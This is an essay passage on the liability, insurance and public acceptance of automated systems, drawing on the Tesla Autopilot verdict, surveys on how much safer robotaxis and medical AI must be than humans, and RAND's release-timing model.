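Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a company can behave recklessly and still be responsible for only a third of the harm. The stronger objection is that Tesla's conduct wasn't reckless enough to justify any punishment under Florida law. An association of American insurers has joined a brief supporting Tesla.

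Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). If the only possible outcomes were the full verdict and nothing, $60 million would have been a fair price at a 25 percent chance of losing. The result shows how much the cost of one case can vary, but it doesn't prove that Tesla misjudged its chances.

### Why a company pays more than a driver

A private driver who kills someone rarely pays close to these amounts, because the victim's family can seldom collect much more than the driver's insurance will pay. In 2019, Florida did not require most drivers to carry any insurance for injuries to other people. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. His 67 percent share of the losses would have been $86 million, and few private drivers could pay even a hundredth of that.

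Companies can face large awards even when no automation is involved. Law360's *Schneider Fights $47M Verdict In Ga. Crash Death Appeal* describes a verdict against a freight company and one of its drivers over a single death in 2017. The $47 million isn't far below the $59 million that the Florida jury assigned to Benavides's death before dividing the blame. In August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded (Rabb 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). These cases aren't typical, since they made the news because the sums were large, but they suggest that the defendant's wealth matters more to the size of an award than whether software was driving.

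A defendant's wealth makes a lawsuit worth the expense, and it can also influence the jury's award. Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that the company was worth about $77 billion, or $33.7 million for each day since the crash (at that rate, $200 million equals about six days).

A company also keeps records, while a driver who looks away for two seconds leaves little evidence of what he saw or thought. Tesla's car recorded what its cameras detected, and the company had documents about its design decisions and reports of earlier crashes. Such records can show that a company knew of a danger and did not fix it, which looks much worse to a jury than a moment's inattention. They can also help a company, and Tesla cited its own tests and warnings in its defence.

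Cummings believes the jury awarded punitive damages because Tesla had concealed crash data, which a forensic expert later recovered. Tesla denies tampering with any data and says the judge ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages. If Cummings is right about the jury's motives, part of the $200 million is a penalty for concealment, as with Cruise, and is weak evidence of how dangerous Autopilot was.

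A driverless taxi company would usually have no driver to share the blame with. If it were wholly responsible for the same crash, it would owe $129 million in compensation alone, based on the jury's valuation. A settlement with one severely injured person can be several times smaller than a jury's valuation of another's injuries. Cruise settled with the pedestrian injured in its crash for $8 million to $12 million, whereas the jury valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million.

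Verdicts are also a biased sample. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It has settled many other cases, including one in September 2026 over a car that hit a parked fire engine. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms of that settlement are confidential. An insurer that used the Florida verdict to estimate the cost of an average fatal crash would charge far too much.

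### Greater harm or a transfer

The crash did the same harm whether Tesla pays $243 million or nothing. Like the hospital's damages discussed earlier, the payment is a transfer, so a city comparing robotaxis with human drivers should leave it out.

The compensation part of an award can still serve as a rough estimate of the harm. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it assesses safety rules, less than a quarter of the jury's $59 million. The two need not match, because a court looks at one family's loss, while the department uses what people pay to avoid small risks. But a comparison that valued deaths by robotaxi at jury awards and deaths by human drivers at insurance limits would make the robotaxi look worse even if both killed people equally often.

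Economists have an argument for making a company pay more than the harm it caused. If victims win compensation in only one case out of five, a company that pays just for the harm in those cases bears a fifth of the total and has too little reason to be careful. Multiplying each award by five corrects this. The Florida verdict sets Tesla's payment at 5.7 times its share of the losses, which would be about right if the company paid for a little over one in six of the harms it was responsible for. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the jury chose the amount to punish Tesla rather than to reflect an estimate of that proportion.

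Awards that are too large also do harm. The states supporting Tesla argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). One award a year as large as the one against Tesla would cost Waymo about $1.20 a mile at its mileage in early 2026, more than the $1 a mile saved in the invented taxi comparison. An operator pays for the crashes it causes but receives nothing for most of those it prevents, so large enough awards could drive out a service that saves lives. Spread over a fleet of 20,000 cars, the same yearly award would cost about 24 cents a mile, so this danger is greatest for small operators that have the money to pay.

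### How missing cover makes a risky system look cheap

Many small operators could not pay the damages for a catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical company with $20 million in assets and a $5 million insurance policy runs a service with a 1 percent chance each year of a $200 million catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened, the company could pay at most $25 million.

| Who bears the loss | If the catastrophe happens | Expected cost per year |
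|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $5 million | $0.05 million |
| Operator, which goes bankrupt | $20 million | $0.20 million |
| Victims | $175 million | $1.75 million |
| Total | $200 million | $2.00 million |

If the insurer charges only its expected claims, the risk costs the operator $250,000 a year, an eighth of the total. If the service saves $1 million a year compared with human practitioners, the operator gains $750,000 a year, while society as a whole loses $1 million. The operator also has little reason to make the service safer. Halving the risk would be worth $1 million a year to society but only $125,000 to the operator, so the operator would refuse a safety measure that cost $500,000.

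Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, and it can give the company with the more dangerous service the lower expected cost. A large operator that could pay the full $200 million faces an expected cost of $2 million a year. If it cut its risk by three-quarters, its expected cost would still be $500,000, twice that of the small operator. A large company can get the same advantage by putting the service into a subsidiary with few assets, if the courts allow it.

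A legal limit on damages would also lower costs for companies that make driver-assistance systems without preventing crashes. Florida's legislature considered a bill to restrict these companies' liability, but the bill stalled in March 2026, according to 快科技.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. If the small operator had to carry $200 million of cover, its premium would be at least $2 million a year and it would probably close the service. But specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million, so such a rule could also shut out a safe operator that could not find an insurer.

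CSIS therefore recommends preparing a government backstop for the largest AI losses, like those the United States created for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. This would ensure that victims were paid, but it would shift the largest losses from them to taxpayers. A risky system would still look cheap to its operator unless the government charged a fee that rose with the risk. Setting that fee would require the same estimates of rare failures that private insurers say they cannot make.

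## What people demand of machines compared with humans

An AI system that passes the break-even rule can still fail, because people may refuse to use it or press their government to ban it. In most surveys, people want a machine to be clearly safer or more accurate than the human it replaces. How much better they want it to be depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

### Four to five times as safe

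Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated how acceptable various yearly death rates would be with human drivers, and another rated the same death rates for self-driving cars. For equal shares of each group to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found that self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe when measured by deaths and 4.0 times as safe when measured by injuries.

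People live with far more risk than these answers suggest they would accept. Half of the Korean respondents would accept human driving only if it killed at most one person in 100,000 a year. The actual figure was 8.5, and Koreans still drive. In China, the actual death rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept. People put up with these risks because they need to travel, and they might also tolerate more risk from self-driving cars than they say they would.

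One explanation for the high demands is that most people think they drive better than average. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66 percent. Respondents also set the lowest level of safety at which they would ride in a self-driving car or, in a separate group, with a human ride-hail driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety.

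Overconfidence may not be the cause, however. In a further experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. On average, these participants ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd. They also demanded less of a human driver, but not significantly less of a self-driving car.

That experiment also shows how much of the demand is specific to machines. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, and a human ride-hail driver to be safer than 68 percent. Both standards are well above the median driver. The standard for self-driving cars is 29 points above the median, but only 11 of those points are specific to machines. A survey that asked only about self-driving cars would have made all 29 points look specific to machines.

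### Driverless cars since 2025

Recent American surveys mostly ask about trust or comfort instead of a safety margin. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, 13 percent of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and six in ten said they were afraid to. Kelley Blue Book reports that AAA surveyed 888 adults and that 53 percent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

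JD Power surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026 for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). Fewer than one in four were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. Some 54 percent had high trust in one to pick up food, but only 31 percent had high trust in one to transport children. The company's index of comfort and willingness to buy was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024.

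U.S. drivers do not seem to dislike automation in general. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) finds that their comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over those years, while their comfort with robotaxis fell.

By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe. That is more than the Chinese and Korean respondents asked for on injuries, yet most Americans still don't want to ride in one. Many have probably never seen the figure, and others may not believe it. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi with average safety, driven either by a person or by itself. The students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable, mainly because they trusted its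 driving less, even though they had been told it was equally safe. People may therefore demand extra safety partly because they expect the real improvement to be smaller than the one claimed.

British respondents seem easier to persuade. In December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety compared with a "careful and competent" human driver, the standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Suraci reports the results in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*.

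| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A slight improvement was enough for most of the British respondents, while a 10 percent improvement satisfied only 11 percent of the Americans. The British respondents reacted to levels the researchers offered, whereas the Americans set their own minimum on a slider that ran up to no accidents at all. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports an even lower threshold from DG Cities' research, in which support for widespread adoption rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if it would cut deaths and serious injuries by just 5 percent. That question was about a national policy, and a person can support a policy without wanting to ride in the car. A regulator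 who based a safety standard on surveys could find support for almost any margin.

Respondents also underestimate the harm that human drivers do. When DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, the average guess was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believes the total is 11,402 and wants driverless cars to halve it is picturing about 5,700 casualties. Reaching that number from the official figure would require an 81 percent cut.

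Explanation can also change people's answers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in three parts of Britain. Beforehand, 38 percent thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73 percent did. Many changed their minds when the organisers explained that it meant better than the average driver, because most had rejected average driving as too low a standard. The group was too small to represent the country, and the organisers may have described a higher standard than the law will set.

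### How accurate a medical AI must be

In 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues asked a similar question of random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, reported in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). They described how well a nurse sorts patients with chest pain, then asked how many cases an AI system should be allowed to get wrong. About 45 percent of the physicians and 31 percent of the public replied.

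| | Nurse | Physicians' standard for AI | Public's standard for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 emergencies, correctly referred | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Of 100 other patients, needlessly referred | 66 | 50 | 50 |

These standards would rule out systems that do better than the nurse. Suppose an AI system refers 90% of emergencies and needlessly refers 60% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them emergencies, the nurse would miss 16 emergencies and refer 594 patients needlessly, while the AI system would miss 10 and refer 540 needlessly. Both groups would still reject the AI system, and using the nurse instead would mean six more missed emergencies and 54 more needless referrals.

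The question's wording encourages strict answers because respondents give up nothing by allowing no misses. Patients answer differently when they have to choose between imperfect options. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered far more to them than whether a human or an AI system made the decision. They also had almost no preference for whether a human or an AI system did the checking. Some commented that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect that view.

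Experiencing human error may also make people less likely to insist on a human. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 64 percent of 146 respondents expected AI to be more accurate than doctors and nurses at finding broken bones. The figure was 86 percent among the 65 who said that staff had at first missed a child's fracture. Those 65 are a surprisingly large share of the respondents, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

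Even people who expect AI to be accurate may want a doctor to answer for it, and better accuracy figures alone would not satisfy that demand. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36 percent of respondents thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors and 29 percent thought it would not, but 71 percent thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI.

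### Stated fears and actual use

Few surveys about driverless cars compare the views of people who have ridden in one with those of people who have not. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Nearly 72 percent of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. In JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), 76 percent of people who had taken a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, 56 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

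Some of this gap comes from selection, since people who are afraid of robotaxis are unlikely to book one. The riders were also richer and better educated, and people with more money or education tend to be more comfortable with the cars whether or not they have ridden in one. Surveying the same people before and after a first ride would separate the effect of riding from these differences. National averages can't yet do this because only 7 percent of adults have ridden. Even if riding raised the share who are comfortable from 21 to 72 percent, the national figure would have risen by less than four points.

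The 7 percent figure is probably too high. It would represent nearly 19 million people, and at half a million rides a week, Waymo would need about nine months to give each of them one ride. Waymo reached that pace only recently, and many of its passengers ride repeatedly. Some respondents were probably thinking of driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's.

In medicine, people already use AI more readily than their stated standards would suggest. Arvidsson and colleagues cite surveys in which 17 percent of Americans used generative AI for health questions at least monthly, and 25 percent of British family doctors used general-purpose AI tools in 2025. Probably few of these users have seen a sensitivity figure for their own kind of question. Asking a chatbot about a rash is a much smaller commitment than letting software diagnose heart attacks, but these surveys do suggest that people relax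 their standards when a service is free and immediate. Surveys taken before a service arrives can measure how much opposition a politician would face, but they are weak evidence of how many people will use it once it is cheap and familiar.

### Blame and damages

People seem to punish a failure more severely when it comes from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants set damages for victims of a house fire. They awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, if a smoke alarm had caused the fire than if a refrigerator had caused the same harm. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies risk the same reaction when they market driverless cars mainly on safety.

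The same aversion can lead people to accept more risk overall. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed to work in 2 percent of cases to one that failed in 1 percent but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, that choice would leave 100 more unprotected to avoid harming one. If the vaccine's harm is as bad as the disease, the choice reduces total harm only when fewer than one in 100 unprotected people would catch the disease.

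When a person and a machine share the driving, people may blame the person more. The paper *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* gives this result in its title. The Florida jury in the Autopilot case also blamed the driver more but still ordered Tesla to pay large punitive damages, so the share of blame and the size of the punishment are evidently separate judgements.

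Neither experiment compares a machine with a person when each does the same job alone, as a robotaxi and a taxi driver do. A direct test would describe the same crash to two groups, changing only whether a human or a machine was driving, and ask both to set the damages. Lehner and Yeo need evidence of that kind to support the penalty they invented for misses that a human would have avoided.

### Releasing early or waiting

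If people reject self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, a government could wait for much safer ones. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for estimating how waiting would affect road deaths. Its inputs include how quickly the cars spread, how they change the amount people travel, and how safe they are at first and later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran for the United States.

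| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars learn from experience on the road and are about 90 percent safer than humans by 2035. In all 500 scenarios, early release saves at least as many lives in the long run as waiting.

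Cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would account for very few of the 1.1 million lives saved. If the cars' safety and their share of traffic both rose steadily, and human driving would otherwise kill 37,000 people a year, the cars would save only about 50,000 lives before 2035. Almost all the benefit comes later, because an early start puts many more people in very safe cars by the 2040s. The result therefore depends on cars improving faster once they are on sale and on the public continuing to buy them after the first deaths.

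Kalra and Groves both doubted the second assumption. Groves warned that if the public was not ready for deaths, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. But if the cars were released in 2020 and soon banned for 20 years, they would return in about 2040, when the cautious policy would just be starting. Early release would do worse only if the ban lasted longer, development stopped or lasting distrust slowed sales. If a backlash cut the lives saved by 2070 to 200,000, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash was above 58 percent.

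Experience so far suggests a lower chance that a crash would close the self-driving car industry. AAA found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, after deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Robotaxi services grew anyway, and regulators later restricted Cruise and Waymo without closing the industry. A crash that killed a busload of children might lead to a much harsher response, and nobody can estimate that from the milder cases.

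Regulators also could not check whether a car met a standard of being 10 percent safer than a human driver. Even an estimate based on Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles could be off by 20 percent, so a car that appeared 10 percent safer could actually be more dangerous. Requiring a larger margin protects against that error, though the public may want one for other reasons.

Companies have avoided both of RAND's scenarios by adding robotaxis city by city. A fleet of a few thousand cars exposes few people to an undiscovered fault and still collects hundreds of millions of miles of evidence. Some people now want to speed this up. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that researchers stop the trial early and give it to everyone. Waymo's record partly supports the comparison for injuries on city streets, but not yet for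 deaths.

### Whether harm from machines should count for more

People find a risk less acceptable when it is new, outside their control or potentially catastrophic, according to research that Liu, Wang and Vincent cite. A government could respect this by counting each death caused by a machine as, say, two. The case for doing so depends on which feature of the risk justifies the extra weight.

Pedestrians never agreed to the risk that driverless cars impose on them, as some argue, but they never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either. A robotaxi reduces the risk imposed on them if it replaces a more dangerous human driver. Americans also seem to draw little distinction between being near a self-driving car and riding in one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22.0 percent were comfortable walking or cycling near one, slightly fewer than the 24.7 percent who were comfortable riding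 alone in one.

Unfamiliarity is a better reason for caution, because a new system may have shared faults that nobody has discovered. But the break-even rule already includes a tail cost for such faults, so doubling the weight of each death would count the same danger twice. This allowance should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops wanted far more proof before the cars arrived than they thought they would want later, and one pointed out that people trust planes because planes have been around for so long.

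Unequal risk is the most convincing reason for extra weight, since total harm can fall while one group suffers more. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year in some region, and robotaxis would kill 30 occupants and 25 pedestrians. The robotaxis would save 45 lives overall, but five more pedestrians would die. To reject them on these numbers, a government would have to count a pedestrian's death as more than ten times as bad as an occupant's. It could more sensibly accept them on condition that the operator made them safer around pedestrians, for example by lowering their speed.

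The people who benefit from self-driving cars may also differ from those who bear the risks. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.6 percent of adults in the highest-income households had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.4 percent in the lowest-income group. Three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to want this as those who had not.
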